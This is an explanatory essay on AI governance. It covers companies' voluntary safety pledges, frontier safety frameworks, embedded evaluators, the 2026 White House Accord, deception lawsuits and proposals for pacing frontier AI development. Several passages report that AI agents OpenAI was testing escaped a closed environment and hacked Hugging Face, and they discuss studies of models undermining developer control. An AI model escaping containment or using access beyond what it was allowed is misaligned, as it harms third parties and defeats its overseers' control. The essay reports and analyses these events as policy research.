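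Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp weighed these problems in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), which draws on the history of trade, environmental and arms control agreements. A central international body would have more political power, and taking part in it would require fewer resources than attending many separate forums. It might also prevent forum shopping. But it could be slow to adapt, and it would have to choose between strict rules with few members and weak rules with many, as Barrett described for climate treaties. They also thought that forum shopping could sometimes be useful, and that separate institutions might learn to coordinate. They concluded that a well-designed central body could help, but that locking in a bad one might be worse than fragmentation.

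That caution made sense in 2020, when governments knew less about what they would need to control. It is less comforting if the danger could arrive before separate institutions learn to work together, which took about 20 years in West Basin. Elinor Ostrom argued in 2010 that countries and cities should act on climate change without waiting for a global treaty, partly because cutting pollution also brings local benefits such as cleaner air. Some AI rules also have local benefits. For example, incident reports can help the state that collects them. Slowing the development of more capable models is different, because the country that slowed down would bear most of the burden while others shared the benefit or tried to overtake it.

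The Californian basins dealt with harm that crossed their borders by adding a layer of governance that covered the whole river. A court could bind even pumpers who had refused to sign. No court has that power over AI developers in both the United States and China, so any layer covering both countries will have to begin with promises.

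## What AI companies have promised, and what they did

AI companies have been making public promises about safety since 2023, mostly to governments, and some of those promises are now old enough to check. Getting companies to sign has been fairly easy, but the terms have usually been vague, outsiders have had few ways to detect a breach, and a company that broke its word has risked little beyond embarrassment.

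### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Among other things, they promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, to report publicly what the models could do, and to protect the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They all said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

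Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what the 16 companies had done by the end of 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed that it had done what the item described. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements. The whole team settled the rest.

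The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80 per cent, and Apple came last with 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did much better on some promises than on others:

| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 100% |
| Label AI-made images and audio (only companies that make them) | 84% |
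| Share safety information with other companies | 56% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% |
| Share safety information with governments | 13% |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0% |

(For model weights, Wang and colleagues give 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another. The scores they report for individual companies are consistent only with the lower figure.)

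The perfect score in the first row is not very surprising, because a company that describes what its model can do is also advertising it. The low score for protecting weights is harder to interpret. A company may have good security and not disclose it, and Wang and colleagues accept that full disclosure could help thieves. Their study measures what companies disclosed publicly, which is all an outsider could check.

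The scores also can't show that the commitments changed the companies' behaviour. The companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent and the September group 45 per cent, but the early signers may already have been more careful. FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* made the same point about cause after the 2024 election. FedScoop asked all 16 companies whether they would keep their promises under President Trump, and only a handful commented publicly. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

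The July commitments covered only models more powerful than any the industry had released, so a company could keep its newest model outside them by staying just behind the leader. The September version instead covered models more powerful than a company's own best existing model. Neither version included monitoring or penalties for breaking the promises. Wang and colleagues recommend at least requiring companies to report, perhaps six months after signing, what they have done about each commitment.

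### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The next promises came at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which covered the most capable models. The list later grew to 20. Each company promised to publish a framework setting out which risks it would consider intolerable and what it would do if a model came close to them. The frameworks were due by the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025, according to *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025). According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the signatories also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below their thresholds.

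Late in 2025, eight of the 20 companies still had not published a safety framework, so at most 12 met the deadline. The eight included all three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. Most of the leading Western developers did publish frameworks. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists frameworks from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. But OpenAI and Anthropic had published theirs in 2023, before they promised to, so the Seoul commitments required little new of them. This fits Barrett's finding that agreements attract many members when they add little to what the members would have done anyway.

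A company could also keep this promise by publishing a weak framework, since each company chose its own thresholds. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the scores were low. They acknowledge that this may be natural in such a young field, but they found many commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept them.

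### What happens if a rival is less careful

A company that promises to hold back a dangerous model must also decide what to do if a competitor releases one. Holden Karnofsky proposed an escape clause for this case, and the two best-known frameworks have each contained a version of it.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge that it is doing so, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. According to the framework, the last condition is meant to avoid a race to the bottom.

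A race to the bottom is still possible when companies stay slightly ahead of the least careful one. Suppose four developers keep their safeguards at 8 on a scale of 10, and a fifth releases a similar model with safeguards at 3. If the other four have OpenAI's clause, each may lower its safeguards to just above 3, so the least careful developer sets the standard for everyone.

The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but whether it works depends on the kind of harm. Suppose one unsafe model creates a 2 per cent chance of a catastrophe each year. If the danger is that terrorists will get instructions for a weapon, which they can already get from the first model, a second unsafe model adds very little risk. If the danger is that a company will lose control of its own model, each unsafe model is a separate chance of disaster, and five of them create a 9.6 per cent risk each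 year. A company could reasonably use the clause in the first case, but using it in the second would increase the risk.

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, except in extreme emergencies. By late 2024 the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new version relies more on published safety plans and regular risk reports.

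The company argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, and it could no longer do safety research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft of the policy, warned in the same article that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually, with no single moment that raised the alarm.

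The two-firm prisoner's dilemma supports Kaplan up to a point, since a firm that promised to be careful whatever its rival did ended up with nothing. But the new policy is uncomfortably close to the behaviour of the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' race, which knew the size of its lead and took only as much care as that lead allowed. The policy is also harder to check than OpenAI's clause. Anyone can see that a rival has released a model, but Anthropic would have to estimate its lead because that depends on models that rivals keep secret. An escape clause also doesn't make rivals more careful. A public offer to pause if named competitors also paused, with some agreed way to check, would give them a reason to pause, and Anthropic would be no worse off if they refused.

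### Embedded evaluators, from pledge to contract

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had two days on site at first and six in total, and there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or overconfident.

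That September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a more permanent arrangement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on every frontier developer (a company whose models are among the most capable of the day) to accept embedded evaluators, independent assessors who work inside the company with "ongoing, employee-like access", as bank supervisors sometimes do. The evaluators would check whether the company was following its own safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trained them. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other developers. The essay's other two steps concern slowing down together, and Amodei presented the evaluators as the way to verify any such agreement.

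On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly promised that OpenAI would do the same. Ten days later, OpenAI published the principles it wanted assessors to follow. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), these included time to fix problems before the assessors published them. Such a delay is normal for security flaws, because publishing them immediately helps attackers, but it is harder to justify for a finding that a company has broken a promise.

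OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz has set out the terms in detail:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Length and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success | Narrower than METR had proposed; a second study, of monitoring, is not yet final |
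| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own tests of alignment are | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027; may not publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

The assessors will see training data, source code, unfinished versions of models and other material that outsiders normally can't. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) had argued in September that testing finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The new agreements are a clear improvement on that point.

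Access to people is more restricted. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, and the assessors must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. None of the four organizations can read Slack, where employees discuss their work. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that such conversations "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

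OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from what it publishes, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. If an employee tells Apollo that somebody switched off a monitoring system, Apollo may publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to describe such limits an essential part of the agreement. That right is useful because readers will at least know where the gaps are, but reporting that a claim could not be confirmed does much less damage to a company than describing what happened.

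Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed said the company was retreating from Altman's promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face incident. He called the phrase "employee-like access" an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to drop quietly. The three have their own dispute with the company, and Mother Jones, which made similar criticisms, discloses that its parent organization is suing OpenAI. Still, the terms support the charge. Unlike a typical employee, an evaluator could speak only to approved staff, had no access to Slack and would leave after four months.

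Zvi's more important criticism is that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI is following its own safety practices and commitments, the job Amodei had put first. The pilots may well find dangerous behaviour in models, and OpenAI allowed them voluntarily, but they will do little to raise the chance of catching a broken promise. The dismissals may lower that chance if, as Zvi reports, OpenAI's stated reason was that the three had shared information inappropriately during outside work on safety, because the remaining employees have to wonder what they can safely tell an assessor.

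### The White House Accord

Between Altman's promise and OpenAI's agreements came a much weaker pledge. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed a voluntary accord with Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. It sets out four measures for each company:

- monitor what its models can do and how they behave, in training and in use;
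- give an internal team the power to check that these controls work;
- have an independent outside auditor check them too;
- set up a committee of the board to review what the internal team and the auditor find.

The accord is 308 words long and uses "should" throughout, according to the blog AI Central. As signed, it named no auditors and set no deadlines or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding". WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) notes that the companies were already doing, or had promised to do, some of what the accord asks. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, saw it as an attempt to balance innovation with regulation. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself would reduce the risks.

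The accord also says that it may make sense to turn the measures into law over time. AI Central sees this as a trap for smaller developers, which would have to build from scratch the audit systems that the six signatories already have. That complaint would be reasonable if a law applied to all developers regardless of size. The accord itself is voluntary, so it places little burden on its signatories and none on other developers.

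On 3 December, officials and the companies added deadlines, according to a White House statement reported by Reuters. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for controls that stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and "will aim to" have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

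The accord's deadlines are useful because a missed date is much easier to spot than a lapse in "robust internal controls". But each company writes its own minimum standards and hires its own auditor, and a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty. Responsible Care began in much the same way, with broad codes and companies that assessed themselves, although the accord has outside auditors from the start.

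A weak pledge can also displace a strong one. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that its November assessments "support our commitments" under the accord. That is plausible, since the accord calls only for an independent auditor. But the assessments fall well short of Altman's promise of 12 September, which OpenAI's announcement did not mention, as Zvi pointed out.

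### Whether a broken pledge is deception

None of these pledges came with a penalty, but companies that break them might be penalized under American consumer law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. It has used this power many times against companies that broke promises about privacy.

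The FTC could therefore treat some broken safety pledges as deception. How strong its case would be depends on what the company said:

- A statement about current practice is the easiest to challenge. If a company says that it tests its models under constant supervision and it doesn't, the statement is false on the day it makes it.
- A promise about the future is harder. Altman's pledge might count as deceptive if OpenAI had no plan to carry it out when he made it, but a company that changes its mind later has a better defence. The FTC would also have to show that the promise mattered to people who use ChatGPT.
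- A document that says what companies "should" do gives the FTC very little to work with.
- A company that openly revises its policy before acting differently may not have broken a promise at all. Anthropic published its new policy, so anyone who complained about the missing pause would have to show that the change itself had misled customers.

The penalty for a first offence is also small, because the FTC usually can't fine a company for an initial deceptive statement. Instead, it obtains an order that forbids the conduct, and can seek heavy fines if the company violates it. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 after the FTC accused it of breaking privacy promises, and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating it. This resembles the rising penalties that Elinor Ostrom found in lasting fisheries, but the seven years between the two steps would be a very long time in AI.

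AI Central reports that the FTC disclosed on 30 September 2026 that it is investigating how OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies contain their models and what they disclose about incidents. The investigation isn't a finding that any of them broke the law.

States have similar consumer laws and have moved faster. The Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* (2026) reports that Florida sued both in June 2026 under its Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. That case is mostly about harm to ChatGPT users, while California's suit of 16 November is closer to the safety pledges. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports the state's allegation that, before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping, while assuring the public that it tested them under strict controls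 and constant oversight. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found, and points to the reports and safeguards it has produced since. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

California is asking for $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The total depends on how the court counts violations. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says there were 80 known incidents. At one violation each, the total would be $200,000, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. If the court instead counted one violation for each of a million misled Californians, it would be $2.5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the conduct and a judge to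 order better monitoring and more secure testing.

Deception law, like the penalty that Han and colleagues proposed, punishes only broken promises. This is a weakness because the harm can fall on people outside the race. Hugging Face was attacked whether or not it had read OpenAI's assurances. California added a claim of public nuisance, which doesn't depend on a promise. Another risk is that companies will respond to such lawsuits by promising less, or by replacing "will" with "should".

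A law can limit companies' ability to avoid liability by staying silent if it requires them to make promises. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act does this. It also forbids the largest developers to make materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following their published frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. However, a developer can still write a framework that commits it to very little.

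## Plans for AI developers to slow down together

A law can make a developer publish a safety plan, but a developer that slows down to follow its plan still risks falling behind rivals that don't slow down. Several people in the industry have therefore proposed a pacing agreement, in which frontier developers would jointly limit how fast they make their models more capable. Some versions would rely on little more than public embarrassment for enforcement, while others would require an act of Congress.

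### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), designed a scheme that starts with a failed safety test:

1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops work on similar models, restricts access to any it has already released, and publishes no related research.
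3. The developer or a third party tells the other developers, who do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, guards it against theft, finds out why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. Work resumes only when the models meet certain safety thresholds.

Having everyone pause improves on the if-then commitments that Karnofsky described, under which the first developer to reach a tripwire slows down alone. But much depends on which models count as similar, which Alaga and Schuett don't specify. Suppose the leader is three months ahead when its model fails a test, and it pauses for four months. If the runner-up has to stop only when its own model becomes similar, it can train for three more months and catch up. A leader that foresees this has a reason to test its models less thoroughly. Stopping every large training run at once would preserve the lead,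 but it would also stop projects that pose no danger.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, each more binding than the one before:

| Version | Why a developer would pause | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public pressure | It fears criticism | It can skip the tests or hide a failure |
| Agreement among developers | It has promised the others, perhaps in a contract | The others may not find out that a model failed |
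| Shared auditor | One auditor tests everyone's models and reports failures to all | Developers have to let the auditor in |
| Legal duty | It could face fines | The law may not reach foreign developers |

The shared auditor seems the most practical version for companies to set up themselves. Developers no longer decide whether to report their own failures, and rivals don't have to exchange information directly, which might ease antitrust concerns. Every version still needs a definition of failure. In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93 per cent thought developers should pause if they detected "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", but it is harder to agree on which capabilities are dangerous enough.

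### Anthropic's conditional offer

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), the company warned that AI systems might design and train their own successors within two years, a process called recursive self-improvement. Anthropic also said it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so.

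This is a conditional promise, like firm A's offer to be careful if firm B is, so Anthropic loses nothing if its rivals refuse. But the statement leaves open:

- what the others would have to do, since training more slowly is very different from stopping;
- when the pause would end;
- who would judge whether the others had really slowed down;
- which companies count as near the frontier, and in particular whether any Chinese ones do.

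The Tech Trenches post *Same Song, New Ticker* dismissed the offer as "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". That criticism is fair if every rival has to join. Anthropic could make the offer harder to dismiss by adding smaller steps. It could promise a two-week pause if two named rivals did the same and a two-month pause if five did, much as countries in Heitzig's scheme can make several offers at once. It would also have to say "will" instead of "expect to".

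Fudan University pointed out that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing days before the offer. The offer could still have value if the motive was commercial, and rivals could test it by accepting.

### The employees' letter

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signers included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Zvi pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signers wanted to prepare for later coordination and weren't yet asking anyone to slow down. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague, perhaps because the Trump administration had spent the previous two months restricting the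 release of new models.

The letter may have been more useful as the reassurance needed in a stag hunt, because staff at each company could see that senior people at its rivals shared their worry. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave this as a reason for signing and added that companies should start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. But signing doesn't show what a company would do, and OpenAI's Leo Gao wrote beside his signature that nobody was willing to stop unilaterally.

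In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues responded to the letter with a milder design. The government would decide in advance how much automation of AI research is likely to be dangerous. If companies passed that point, the government would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing models. Companies would lose less this way than by leaving their chips and researchers idle. Fist and colleagues were still unsure whether the benefits of pacing would outweigh the harm that badly designed rules could do.

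### Amodei's three steps

Pachocki went further on 6 September, three days after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, he wrote that no company understood alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

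Amodei's plan followed on 12 September. The embedded evaluators were its first step, and the other two were agreements:

- Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help for legal reasons.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

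Amodei wanted developers to take enough time to make each model safe and let outsiders confirm it, without halting training. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weak models of that time. By 2026 he believed an extra year or two of research on current models could greatly reduce the risk. He argued for acting now because AI was speeding up its own development, and because a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage.

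Sam Altman replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier", Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Google DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis runs, and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI also supported the call, while Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. ETV Bharat reported in September that Mark Zuckerberg had pointed to Meta's delay of its Muse model over safety concerns and had implied that the whole industry didn't need to slow down.

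Three of Anthropic's main rivals publicly supported pacing, which is more support than most collective action problems get. But none of them had named a limit or a date, so each could support pacing without changing what it was doing.

### Delays at one company

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, describes what Anthropic had done in the meantime without waiting for others. The company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. It said that no particular incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using any new model that advanced the frontier to do research on making later models more capable, but safety research was exempt. Dozens of technical staff had moved to safety and security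 work, and more than 100 others were to follow, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because the leading American developers are usually only a few months apart, and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months. If nobody else slowed down, six weeks would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and 12 to 23 per cent of a six-to-12-month lead over Chinese developers.

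Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, that nobody outside will see training begin, and that the company decides when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic also decides what counts as safety research and what counts as capabilities research under the 14-day rule.

The best evidence that the delay is real is Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October, in which the company told investors that it had recently delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month. The prospectus deserves more trust than an essay because a false statement in it could bring legal penalties. Embedded evaluators could settle whether the delay is real by comparing the training plans with the logs, but Anthropic could still end the delay whenever it liked.

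OpenAI had also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, "at a real competitive cost". These pauses show that companies will voluntarily accept some delay. But each company paused separately, so neither could count on the other's restraint when deciding how long to wait.

### A limit the companies would share

On 22 November, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits tied to perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Its log-perplexity is the average of −ln *P*, where *P* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a 50 per cent chance would score ln 2, or about 0.69, and better predictions lower the score.

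The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) describes a plan in which developers would promise not to go below an agreed perplexity score until they had reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. It also reports the scores that OpenAI published, which were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model, at about 0.76, began to solve open problems in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further large changes between 0.70 and 0.68.

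Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. To pass the first limit, a developer would mainly have to show that people could still monitor its models.

Pachocki himself listed several flaws in perplexity, according to Mint's *Explained*. Developers use different test text, so their scores aren't comparable, and OpenAI's scores come from private code, so outsiders can't repeat the test. An independent body could fix much of this by testing every model on the same secret text and scoring it per character, since models divide text into tokens differently. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and near that minimum, a tiny improvement might bring a large jump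 in ability.

The more serious flaw is that perplexity leaves out everything a model gains after pretraining, including the ability to reason step by step. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, despite nearly three years of progress between them. If companies capped perplexity alone, they could keep competing in the later stages of training, much as governments competed by narrowing the tax base when their tax rates were stable. Pachocki would therefore combine perplexity with other measurements.

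He didn't set an initial limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* adds that OpenAI doesn't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the limit. The proposal attracts the parties and starts to set terms, but it doesn't yet provide for detecting or penalizing violations. Publishing the scores was still a useful concession, because it gave rivals information about OpenAI's progress before any of them had promised to do the same.

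### A waiting period set by law

Amodei wants Congress to set the limits, because a single company can put the public at risk by abandoning a voluntary commitment. He proposes requiring developers to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests by government agencies or licensed third parties, and accept embedded evaluators. Authorities could block the training or release of a model that passed certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor, and Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that a qualified agency could extend the wait.

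Amodei aptly compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Suppose the research for each new model takes 45 days with help from the latest model, and researchers use the previous model during the wait. If the latest model makes research *k* times as fast as the previous one did, a wait of *w* days adds *w*(1 − 1/*k*) days to the research, unless the researchers finish before the wait ends.

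| Speed of research with the latest model, compared with the previous one | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 45 days | 47 days | 54 days | 54 days |
| 2 times | 45 days | 52 days | 75 days | 90 days |
| 4 times | 45 days | 56 days | 90 days | 113 days |

The rule slows research only a little while each model is only slightly more useful than the last. The slowdown is greatest when AI is speeding up research the most. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day version can add at most 14 days per model, so it is mainly a trial of the idea.

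Passing such a law would be hard. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes it needs after the November 2026 elections. But Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 members of the House.

Some critics also suspect that Anthropic wants rules that would hurt its competitors. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025). Albergotti thought Anthropic's leaders were sincere. But sincere people can still write rules that suit large companies. This risk is greatest if the threshold is low, because small firms have less revenue to pay for tests and lawyers.

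Anthropic's usual answer is to exempt small firms. The California and New York laws limit many of their requirements to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, though start-ups say the laws burden them anyway, according to Lawfare. A waiting period for frontier models would hardly affect a start-up today. But if the threshold is a fixed level of capability, small firms will reach it as the technology gets cheaper. Raising the threshold each year would spare them, but it would also let them build models that lawmakers had considered dangerous, and a firm's size shouldn't matter much if the capability it builds is dangerous.

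### Rivals that keep going

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, so its support for pacing had not obviously slowed it down. A domestic law would bind Google but not developers in China, and Trump has cited Chinese competition as a reason for lighter rules.

In reply, Amodei proposes increasing the American lead so that companies have time to be careful. He would block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off China's remote access to data centres, and protect models better against theft. This makes sense as a way to gain time, but it is hard to reconcile with his hope of an agreement with China, because Chinese developers have little reason to slow down alongside companies that are trying to hold them back. Wiblin sees the controls as leverage for negotiating a future treaty, which would work only if the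 United States were willing to relax them.

Anthropic was speeding up its own AI development while calling for a slowdown. METR studied the company's internal data from August to October 2026 and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. METR very tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, so if the pace had doubled, it would have risen by only about a fifth without AI.

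At double its old pace, Anthropic makes 104 weeks' worth of progress in a year. If all its progress stopped for six weeks, it would still make 92 weeks' worth. The delay is small compared with the acceleration, and in practice it holds up only one stage of training for one model. This is compatible with the case for pacing, because a company that finds itself speeding up in a race has more reason to want everyone to slow down. But with so small a delay, Anthropic has yet to show what slowing down would look like.

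METR's estimate may be too high, because it depends on tasks that are easy to check and because progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Readers can't judge this well because, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said that publishing it could show other developers how to go faster.

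In any pacing agreement, the evidence that a company is keeping to a limit may also help its rivals to exceed that limit. To prevent this, an evaluator could see everything and publish only the measured pace. Each company would then have to trust the evaluator's judgement about the others, which is easier if one evaluator has equal access to all of them, as in Alaga and Schuett's shared-auditor version.

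### Slowing down or stopping

Some people think that slowing down isn't enough, and want developers everywhere to stop work towards superintelligence until they know how to build it safely. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build superintelligence first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

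Zvi replies that Amodei should say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. This question separates the arguments well, because fear of authoritarian states is no longer a reason to continue once they have stopped too. The benefits of AI would still be a reason, but a pause would mostly delay them, while a disaster could be permanent. So the disagreement is mainly about whether developers can make these systems safe while continuing to build them. Zvi finds that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes they can, or how he would notice if he were wrong.

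In one way, a complete stop would be simpler to verify than a pacing agreement, because inspectors would only have to find a large training run and not also judge how much more capable the resulting model is. But a single company that cheated during a stop would be the only one still advancing, so the penalty for cheating would have to be much larger.

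## When an agreement to slow down breaks antitrust law

If AI developers agreed to slow down or stop, they would be competitors agreeing to give their customers less. Antitrust law, called competition law in most countries outside the United States, exists largely to prevent such agreements. It makes no automatic exception for companies with a good reason, so a developer's lawyers might advise against a pacing agreement that its safety staff wanted.

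### How a sound contract becomes evidence

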